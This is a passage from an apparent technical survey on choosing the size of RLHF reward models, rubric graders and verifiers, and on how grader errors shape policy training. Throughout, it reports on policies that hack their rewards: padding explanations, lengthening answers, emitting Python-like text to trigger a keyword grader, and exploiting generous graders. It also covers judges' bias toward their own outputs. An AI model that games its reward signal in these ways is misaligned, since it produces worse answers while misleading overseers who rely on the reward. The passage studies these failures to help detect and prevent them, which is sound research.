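InstructGPT's reward model was about 29 times smaller than its policy, and NVIDIA's was up to nine times larger than its policy. Closed laboratories rarely disclose the size of either model, so we can't tell from the table what ratio the largest current models use. The projects with relatively large reward models all trained fairly small policies, so the compute for a big reward model was manageable. An experiment that varies only the reward model's size is a better guide than these ratios.

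### The first size experiments

Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and found that accuracy on held-out comparisons rose steadily with size. To test robustness, they split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against the first model and scored the policy's answers with the second. The two models' scores were similar early in training, but later the first model's were higher. Larger reward models were more robust, but each policy was as large as its reward model, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the two sizes.

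Gao and colleagues separated them by fixing the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varying only the reward model, from 3 million to 3 billion. Their gold evaluator was InstructGPT's own reward model. It scored pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher score always counted as preferred, so the labels contained no simulated human error. Each reward model learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. Two formulas fitted the gold score during optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

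best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors catch up. The team had settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small fall in β can move the peak a long way. For illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.40. The gold score then peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.35, the peak rises to 2.24 at a KL divergence of 41, so the policy can drift about twice as far in KL divergence before the gold score starts to fall. But at a KL divergence of 4, the two gold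 scores are 1.45 and 1.51, so a short run would barely distinguish the two reward models.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, on which its score no longer tracks quality. If its errors were only well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it wouldn't fall. On this reading, a larger reward model delays over-optimisation because it generalises better to unfamiliar answers.

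Policy size made much less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the reward model overestimated that score by nearly the same amount. These results held for reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. They suggest that a larger policy doesn't necessarily need a larger reward model, but the comparison covers only two policy sizes. According to the paper, its trends may also break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

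The gold evaluator in this experiment was a reward model built on GPT-3, like the models it tested. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, measured policies on ordinary benchmarks instead. They trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of chat preferences and correctness labels for maths and code, then used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the policy's average score on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, which was 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

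| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model is ahead in every row, by at most 1.6 points. On AlignBench, which tests the quality of chat answers in Chinese, the smaller one did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfitted the noise in human preferences, though they didn't test this.

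Here too, larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. The reward model may have been too weak for the larger policy, or the larger policy may just have had less left to learn. Both reward models also worked better for picking good answers in best-of-n than for training the policy to write them, so policy training was part of what limited the gains.

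### Reward models up to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a wider range of sizes. They trained four reward models from Qwen2.5-Instruct checkpoints on 82,000 preference pairs, then used these models to train the same policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0% |
| 14B | 93.2% |
| 32B | 93.6% |
| 72B | 95.2% |

Accuracy rises with size, but the starting checkpoint also matters. A reward model that started from Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 91.7%, 1.5 points below the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. That gap is bigger than the one between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Starting the largest model from WorldPM's forum-pretrained checkpoint helped early in training, but final accuracy was a point lower, at 94.1%.

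The 72-billion-parameter reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, under style control, an optional correction for answer length and formatting. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model scored much higher without style control than with it, because it had learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

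The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, than the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter one, even though the training prompts excluded maths. On code, the size of the reward model changed results by less than 1%.

The smallest reward model also made training unstable. With a KL penalty, the best checkpoint before collapse came at step 350. Averaging the loss within each answer first, so that long answers didn't dominate, moved it to step 550, and squashing the rewards to between −1 and 1 moved it to step 950. Squashing the rewards raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-controlled score from 46.6 to 45.8, so some of the apparent gain probably came from style. Training against the 72-billion-parameter model was stable without any of these measures.

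Two other papers used general language models as reward models, without training them on preference pairs, and found diminishing returns. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language policy using Qwen2.5-Instruct reward models of four sizes. Before training, the policy scored 69.1% on V*, a test of visual search. After training, it scored 80.1% with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, 85.9% with 14 billion, 88.0% with 32 billion and 90.1% with 72 billion. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 5.8 points, and each later increase in size added 2.1.

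*RANGER* (2026) trained an agent to retrieve information from graphs, using a language model's judgements of relevance as the reward. A judge with 24 billion parameters gave much better results than one with 8 billion, but one with 128 billion was only marginally better still. The smallest judge scored most generously and the largest most strictly. The paper suggests that small judges make more errors, which inflates their scores and may give the agent weaknesses to exploit.

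### Judges larger than the policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether enlarging a reward model still helps once it is bigger than the policy. The policies wrote short stories. The reward models were generative judges that picked the better of two stories, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

The gold evaluator was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 22,000 other pairs, which became the training data for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded for matching them.

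Policy training used an online form of DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The trainer dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out and otherwise used it for a DPO update. Each run lasted about 460 steps. Every ten steps, the team collected stories from the policy, and the gold evaluator compared stories from different runs and stages. The team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons.

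The table gives the results for a policy with 4 billion parameters. Each figure is the average of the run's five best ratings.

| Judge | Answer-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

Larger answer-only judges continued to train better policies even when the judge was much larger than the policy. The policy trained by the 14-billion-parameter judge led the one trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge by 163 points, which means the gold evaluator would choose its stories over the other policy's about 72% of the time. Reasoning judges did best at 8 billion parameters.

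Raychev and colleagues also fitted a line to the logarithms of the judge and policy sizes. For answer-only judges, each doubling of judge size corresponds to 136 points. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters is 1.8 doublings, so the line predicts a gain of about 246 points, roughly 50% more than the 163 observed. The fit includes judges as small as 0.6 billion parameters, so the smaller judges probably gained more from each doubling. Its typical error is 51 points, which is more than the difference between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges. The fit supports the general trend of gains with judge size but is too rough to predict how much a particular larger judge would add.

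Doubling the policy's size added more, 176 points. With answer-only judging, a policy with 8 billion parameters and a judge with 4 billion reached 1645, while the reverse arrangement reached 1513. With reasoning judges, the arrangement with the larger judge did better, 1488 to 1402. The better way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge therefore depended on whether the judge wrote out its reasoning. These comparisons are by parameter count, so they leave out the extra compute that written reasoning takes.

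### Accurate judges that trained worse policies

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories. But the answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy (0.6 billion parameters), where the reasoning judge did slightly better. The average difference was 107 points in favor of the answer-only judge, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in five settings.

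Extra training could also make the judge less useful. A reasoning judge had 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

The policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, while those trained by answer-only judges lost 60. One run in a separate comparison looks like over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that trained it rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 502. By the end, an untrained judge of the same size had produced a better policy.

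Larger policies also peaked earlier under reasoning judges, at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, whose two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Both results could hold if larger policies reached a given KL divergence in fewer steps, but Gao and colleagues' larger policy took more. Policy size may matter more when the judge is easier to exploit, though one run per setting is too few to establish that.

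These results don't show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The choice of gold evaluator could matter too, since it was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family and may therefore share preferences with the answer-only judges.

To check this, the team used Qwen3-235B, a larger model with a different scoring guide, to compare 80 pairs of stories from each side's best checkpoints. It chose the answer-only side in 42 of them, or 52.5% (95% interval: 42% to 63%). The paper calls this inconclusive, and the result does leave open which side is better. But the gold ratings of those checkpoints imply that the answer-only side should win about 75% of the comparisons, so by the second judge's choices the advantage was much smaller, if it existed at all.

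The audit compared the two kinds of judge but not judges of different sizes, so the evidence for gains from larger judges still comes from one gold evaluator. A high rating from that evaluator doesn't guarantee good writing. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The trained judges covered only creative writing, so the size of the effect may be quite different for factual questions or code.

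### Small reward models that kept up

Yin and colleagues concluded that a small reward model is enough. They trained a Qwen3-4B-Base policy with PPO on 5,000 chat prompts, varying only the reward model. The three reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so all had learned from the same preference pairs.

| Reward model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MATH500 | GPQA |
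|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.5 | 4.3 | 71.6 | 43.4 |
| 3B, from Llama 3.2 | 80.3 | 54.0 | 78.6 | 41.9 |
| 4B, from Qwen3 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.0 | 42.9 |
| 8B, from Llama 3.1 | 79.4 | 61.2 | 79.2 | 49.0 |

The smaller reward models did at least as well as the largest on Arena-Hard and came close to it on maths. They were more than 7 points behind on AlpacaEval 2, another test of chat quality, and 6 or 7 points behind on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

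Repeating a similar run with a different random seed changed the scores by 0.4 points on Arena-Hard, 1.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.0 on GPQA, which gives some idea of the noise. The gap between reward models on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore probably real, while the gap on GPQA is less certain. All three reward models improved the policy enormously, as Yin and colleagues say, but their results don't show that size made no difference.

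The starting checkpoints also complicate the comparison. The 4-billion-parameter reward model came from the same family as the policy, which may have helped it, since PPO did poorly when the two came from different families. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models both came from Llama, though from different releases, so comparing them is fairer. The 8-billion-parameter model did clearly better on AlpacaEval 2 but one point worse on Arena-Hard.

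### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is that small reward models do badly only when preference data is scarce. The Skywork models trained on 26 million pairs, more than 300 times as many as NVIDIA's. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, whether they reached it through more parameters or more data. If so, enough good data could make up for a small model.

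But more data helps large reward models too. In the same experiments, they generally improved faster than small ones as data increased, which would widen the gap between them. Skywork's Qwen3-based models also kept improving with size. Plentiful data probably explains why a small reward model can be good, but it doesn't explain why a larger one would stop being better.

Whether a larger reward model helps may depend more on the noise in its labels than on the type of task. Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped with reasoning but not with chat, yet Raychev and colleagues found large gains in creative writing, a highly subjective task. Raychev's labels came from a single consistent evaluator, while human preferences contain disagreements that a large model can overfit. No experiment here varied label noise separately from the type of task.

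Training length is a more plausible explanation. By the formula for reinforcement learning, reward models of different sizes give similar results early in training and diverge later. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, the policy generated about 61,000 answers in total. NVIDIA's standard recipe runs for around 800 steps with 1,024 answers each, or about 820,000 answers, so a weakness in a small reward model has much more time to show up.

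The shorter runs also stopped while the policy was still improving. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 45.1 after ten epochs to 61.2 after fifteen. Nobody has continued these runs with both small and large reward models, so it is unclear whether the small ones would have fallen further behind.

Differences between the benchmarks explain more of the conflict. The small reward models tied with the large one on Arena-Hard without style control but lost to it on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Style control exposed the same weakness in NVIDIA's smallest reward model. A small reward model that has learned to prefer longer or more polished answers can produce a policy whose answers appeal to an automatic judge because they are longer or more polished.

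The evidence for this is incomplete. Yin and colleagues report style-controlled Arena-Hard scores only for runs with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and those scores fell by less than 3 points. Applying the same correction to the policies trained with the smaller reward models would be an easy way to test the explanation. For now, a tie on a benchmark that doesn't correct for style is weak evidence that two reward models are equally good.

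### Picking a size

In these experiments, results improved as reward models approached the policy's size and often kept improving beyond it. None of the experiments found a threshold at that size, so there is no particular reason to match it exactly. A much smaller reward model can also be useful, as InstructGPT's was, and as POLAR's was with the help of reference answers.

For a policy with up to about 14 billion parameters, a reward model several times larger is worth trying. The cost of serving users often limits the policy's size, but the reward model is used only during training, so a larger one raises only the training cost. The first one or two doublings of the reward model's size are the most likely to be worthwhile.

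A developer who can only use a small reward model should plan a shorter training run, check answer length throughout, and collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Choosing the starting checkpoint carefully can also recover some of the performance lost by using a smaller model. Starting from Qwen2.5 instead of Qwen3 improved NVIDIA's reward model more than increasing its size from 14 to 32 billion parameters.

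There is little published evidence for policies with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hou and colleagues trained a 200-billion-parameter policy, but the detailed comparisons of reward model sizes all used policies with 9 billion parameters or fewer. A developer at that scale can train the policy briefly against two reward models that differ only in size, then compare the results using an evaluator from another model family and correcting for response length. If the larger reward model shows no advantage, the developer should extend both runs to the full planned duration before choosing the smaller one, because over-optimisation may appear only late in training.

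## Choosing the size of a grader that is given answers or rubrics

A grader that is given a reference answer can be much smaller than the policy. It only needs to find the policy's final answer and decide whether it matches the reference, for example by recognising that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number. The difficulty of that task depends on how the answer is written, not on how hard the problem was. Without a reference, a reward model has to judge for itself whether a solution to a maths problem is right, which can take almost as much skill as solving it.

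A rubric does the same for open-ended questions. Its author decides in advance what a good answer contains, and the grader checks each criterion separately. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose a question about painkillers has three criteria. The answer should advise seeing a doctor if the pain persists (weight 5), name two warning signs (weight 3) and state a maximum dose of 4 grams a day (weight 2). An answer that names only one warning sign but meets the other criteria should score 0.7, but a grader that wrongly accepts the single warning sign gives it 1.0. The grader needs no medical knowledge for these checks because the rubric supplies it. A criterion such as "recommends a safe dose" would require the grader to know what a safe dose is.

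### Early evidence for small verifiers

The idea that a small model can check a large one's work predates these graders. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, sampled 100 for each training problem and labelled each correct or incorrect by its final answer. A second GPT-3 model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and selected the one the verifier scored highest.

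A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem up to about 400, then fell, probably because of over-optimisation.

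This verifier had no reference answer at test time, and no policy was trained against it. The result didn't hold at every scale. In *TinyGSM* (2023), enlarging the verifier from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters improved performance on the same benchmark by 7.2%, while enlarging the generator by the same amount improved it by 5.1%.

### A narrow task for the verifier

More recent work tests verifier size during policy training. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, trained policies to answer questions about long documents and to quote relevant passages as they reasoned. One part of the reward came from comparing the final answer with a reference. The other part came from a frozen language model, the verifier, which measured how much easier each quotation was to predict with the document and question than without them:

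reward for a quotation = 1 − (loss with document and question) / (loss without them)

If the loss per token falls from 4.0 to 0.4, the reward is 0.9. A common sentence gets a lower reward because the verifier can predict much of it without the document. The table gives scores on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents.

| Verifier | 8B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (final answer and format only) | 32.80 | 30.42 |
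| 1.7B | 34.59 | 35.09 |
| 4B | 36.23 | 35.44 |
| 32B | 36.83 | 36.08 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy gained 3.4 points with the 4-billion-parameter verifier and 4.0 with the largest one. This 0.6-point difference is within the noise, since one trained policy scored between 35.79 and 37.77 when only the random seed for sampling answers changed.

The reward formula mattered more than the verifier's size. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the absolute rather than the relative fall in loss, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 32.41, slightly worse than with no verifier. They report that the policy tended to quote long or obscure passages, which raised its reward.

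The verifier only predicted text, which a small language model already does well, and did not judge whether an answer was good. This is therefore good evidence for using a small model on a narrow task, but weak evidence about graders that have to interpret criteria.

### Small graders for rubrics

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested graders that check answers against criteria. Most of the graders were probes, which are frozen language models with a linear head trained on GPT-4o's labels to predict whether an answer meets a criterion. They compared the probes with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts, using each grader to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. GPT-4o then scored the trained policies from 0 to 1. Before this training, the policy scored 0.232.

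| Grader | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate grader trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave more rewards near the ends of the scale, leaving GRPO with smaller differences between answers to learn from. If so, recalibrating a large probe's scores might fix the problem. The comparison with written verdicts is biased towards the probes, because GPT-4o both supplied their training labels and scored the final policies.

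*EvoLM* (2026) also got its best result from a 1.7-billion-parameter grader. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model as both the policy and the rubric writer. The policy's average score was 69.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter grader, 67.9% with a 0.6-billion-parameter one and between 66.5% and 69.0% with larger ones, up to 32 billion parameters. The paper suggests that large graders can work with vague criteria, while a small one needs the rubric writer to be precise. These scores differ by less than three points, so it is safer to conclude that the grader's size made little difference.

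*QUBRIC* (2026) found that, with fixed rubrics, training with a 32-billion-parameter grader produced a policy about as good as training with a 235-billion-parameter grader or a proprietary Claude Sonnet model. The Sonnet grader rewarded longer answers, so more outputs from the policy trained with it reached the length limit.

These experiments suggest that a grader with a few billion parameters can be enough when the criteria are precise. But a score based on the same kind of rubric can miss ways the policy got worse.

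### What a weak grader lets through

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked a grader's decisions throughout training against a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They first compared candidate graders with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives false acceptances, where the grader accepted a criterion that the panel rejected, as a share of all decisions.

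| Grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 31.0% |

Across model families, size is a poor guide to how well a model grades. GPT-OSS-20B did nearly as well as a model six times its size, while the larger Qwen model accepted far too many wrong answers. Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller versions accepted more wrong answers, especially on science.

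Mahmoud and colleagues then trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had started accepting since the last check were rejected by all three panel models. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% on both subjects, with no upward trend.

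The same difference appeared on an outside test, HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. The weak grader's reward continued to rise as its policy's HealthBench score fell, so the decline could not be detected from that reward.

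Larger policies didn't exploit the weak grader any faster. In medical runs with 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points in each run. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. The result suggests that a developer who moves from a 7- to a 32-billion-parameter policy doesn't automatically need a larger grader, though a grader that is too weak for the smaller policy will also be too weak for the larger one. Each setting had only one run, and the larger policies trained only with the weak grader.

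Most of the errors came from accepting answers that only appeared to meet a criterion. About 36% of the wrongly accepted answers met only part of a compound criterion, like the single warning sign in the painkiller example. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state, or for a claim without its required support. The remaining 29% covered the right topic or a related concept but not the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria into separate ones may help graders of any size.

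### Problems that a larger grader doesn't fix

Some criteria need expertise that even frontier models lack, and experts disagree about others. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with expert labels on about 3,200 decisions in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 on both, and the three panel models scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, therefore agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o-mini did, but the frontier models did no better than GPT-OSS-120B. Having an expert write the required fact into the criterion may help more than using a larger grader. Where the criterion requires a calculation, a tool-using verifier may also do better than a larger grader.

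Rubrics also leave things out, and a larger grader would only apply an incomplete rubric more accurately. In a sample of 500 rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained policy on 78%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

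Wrong reference answers cause a similar problem. A grader of any size that follows its instructions will reject correct answers that disagree with the reference and accept wrong ones that match it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which training collapsed when the references were random. When the references were wrong answers from another language model, the policy still improved, but by less. If a model wrote many of the references, checking a sample by hand is probably a better use of money than a larger grader.

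### Random and systematic errors

Two graders with the same error rate can have very different effects on a policy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it is equally likely for all answers that are equally correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it can't learn to trigger a random error.

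Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested two flawed graders on GSM8K, using GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy. The normal grader was a program that compared the policy's answer with the reference. Training with it for 80 steps raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. When 10% of its verdicts were randomly flipped, the policy gained 91% as much accuracy with one random seed and 106% as much with another. With a grader that checked only the answer's format, the policy gained 30% and 16% as much. By the end of training with the format grader, 97% of the policy's answers had the right format, so the policy was earning nearly the maximum reward for mostly wrong answers.

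Random flips do little harm because they affect every answer in the same way on average. If the grader flips a share ε of its verdicts, then

average reward = (1 − 2ε) × (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) + ε

When a grader flips 10% of its verdicts at random (ε = 0.1), a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant 0.1 that both share. The gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but correct answers still earn more on average, and the optimiser largely compensates for a uniformly smaller signal. Individual flips also average out over many answers in GRPO, but not in best-of-n, where one wrongly accepted answer can be the one selected. With the same 10% of verdicts flipped, best-of-32 kept only 57% of its possible gain.

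The 106% is a sign of noise between runs, since a flawed grader shouldn't beat an exact one and only one run used the exact grader. The result is evidence that training can tolerate a modest rate of random grading errors, but 10% is not a safe limit in general.

Egashira and colleagues trained policies of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic, using graders that made systematic errors. When the grader rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with an exact grader. False acceptances did lasting harm. A grader that accepted answers close to the correct number soon accepted almost all of the policy's answers, so the policy stopped improving. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy began writing Python-like code followed by arbitrary numbers, and its accuracy fell to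 near zero. This can happen even if very few of the policy's initial answers trigger the error, so a low error rate before training does not show that a grader is safe.

### Generous graders and padded answers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of exploitation exactly. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, citing the features of the request that mattered. Each request's ten features had 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could work out exactly which features determined the decision. The true score penalised both missing and irrelevant features.

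One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. An explanation that cites the three features that matter and five that don't gets full marks from this grader, but only about 0.55 on the true score. The policy learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the grader's final score was 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.87.

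One flawed grader, which was missing a rule, still trained policies with true scores of 0.88 and 0.84, about as good as those trained with the exact grader, because it mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. At the same rate of ranking errors, graders that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too strictly. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend choosing the stricter of two inaccurate graders.

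Random noise did more harm here than on GSM8K. When the grader had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the true score ended lower than it started. With ten features, though, that error rate means about 80% of explanations have at least one feature misread, far more than the 10% of verdicts that Hou flipped.

The direction of the main result is more reliable than its size. In ten replication runs with different models and software, training with the grader that missed padding always did worse than exact training, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The experiments were also limited to policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and to simple arithmetic and artificial access rules. They help a developer decide which errors to look for, but they don't show how large a grader has to be to avoid them, because none of them varied the grader's size.

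### Testing two grader sizes

A developer can check whether a larger grader is worthwhile by comparing two sizes on the policy's own answers. For medical training, *Eat Your Precision* (2026) tested five candidate graders on 40 answers from the untrained policy and chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which agreed with the reference judgements better than two models with around 120 billion parameters did. The test measured agreement by correlation, which can miss a grader's tendency to accept too much, and it covered only answers from before training.

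A fuller version would measure false acceptances before and during training:

1. Choose two graders from the same model family, one several times larger than the other. Give them the same instructions, references and rubrics.
2. Sample a few hundred answers from the current policy and have both graders judge every criterion.
3. Get trusted labels for a random sample of the decisions, from experts or from a panel of stronger models in other families. Include criteria that both graders accepted, since they may share the same mistake.
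4. For each grader, divide the number of criteria it wrongly accepted by the number that the trusted labels reject. If the labels reject 400 criteria and the small grader accepts 60 of them, its false acceptance rate is 15%. If the large one accepts 24, its rate is 6%.
5. Train the policy briefly against the small grader, then repeat the comparison on the new answers. Read the wrongly accepted ones for recurring patterns such as padding.

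If the larger grader has a clearly lower false acceptance rate in either round, the developer should use it. If both rates are low and similar, the small grader is enough for now, but the check is worth repeating during the full run. If both rates are high, the developer should first rewrite vague or compound criteria, correct the references or try another model family.

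## Using the policy, or a relative of it, as the supervisor

The easiest supervisor to obtain is often the policy itself or another model from its family. It shares much of the policy's knowledge, and *RewardBench 2* reports better PPO results with reward models that shared the policy's lineage. But such a supervisor also has many of the policy's blind spots, so it tends to miss the policy's mistakes.

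### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong, and each is correct on 80. The value of the second judge depends on how many of their errors fall on the same answers.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges correct | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Both judges mistaken | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Judges disagree | 32 | 16 | 0 |
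| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |

If the judges' errors are independent, the developer can trust most of the verdicts on which they agree and send the 32 answers on which they disagree to a person. If their errors are identical, they never disagree, so the second judge doubles the cost and adds no information. Policy training makes this worse, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judges wrongly accept.

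Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, since two independent judges with 80% accuracy already agree on 68% of answers by chance. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the middle column the judges agree on 84 answers, so the result is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1.

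### Models that favour their own outputs

Early evidence of bias came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each to choose the better of two summaries, one its own and the other written by another model or a person. The score is the average probability that the model gave its own summary when the pair was shown in both orders, so 0.5 means no preference.

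GPT-4 scored 0.71 on one set of articles and 0.91 on the other. GPT-3.5 scored 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. Llama 2's result is little evidence of fairness, because it reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places. GPT-4 may have written better summaries, and the experiment had no human ratings to rule that out. But when two judges each compared their own summaries with the other's, their scores added up to more than 1. This is indirect evidence of bias, because both judges must have preferred their own summaries on some of the same articles.

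Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the judges preferred their own summaries because they could recognise them. On one dataset, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to identify its own summaries raised its recognition score from 0.54 to 0.90, and its self-preference rose from 0.58 to 0.90. The two measures were correlated across many such runs, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

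### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

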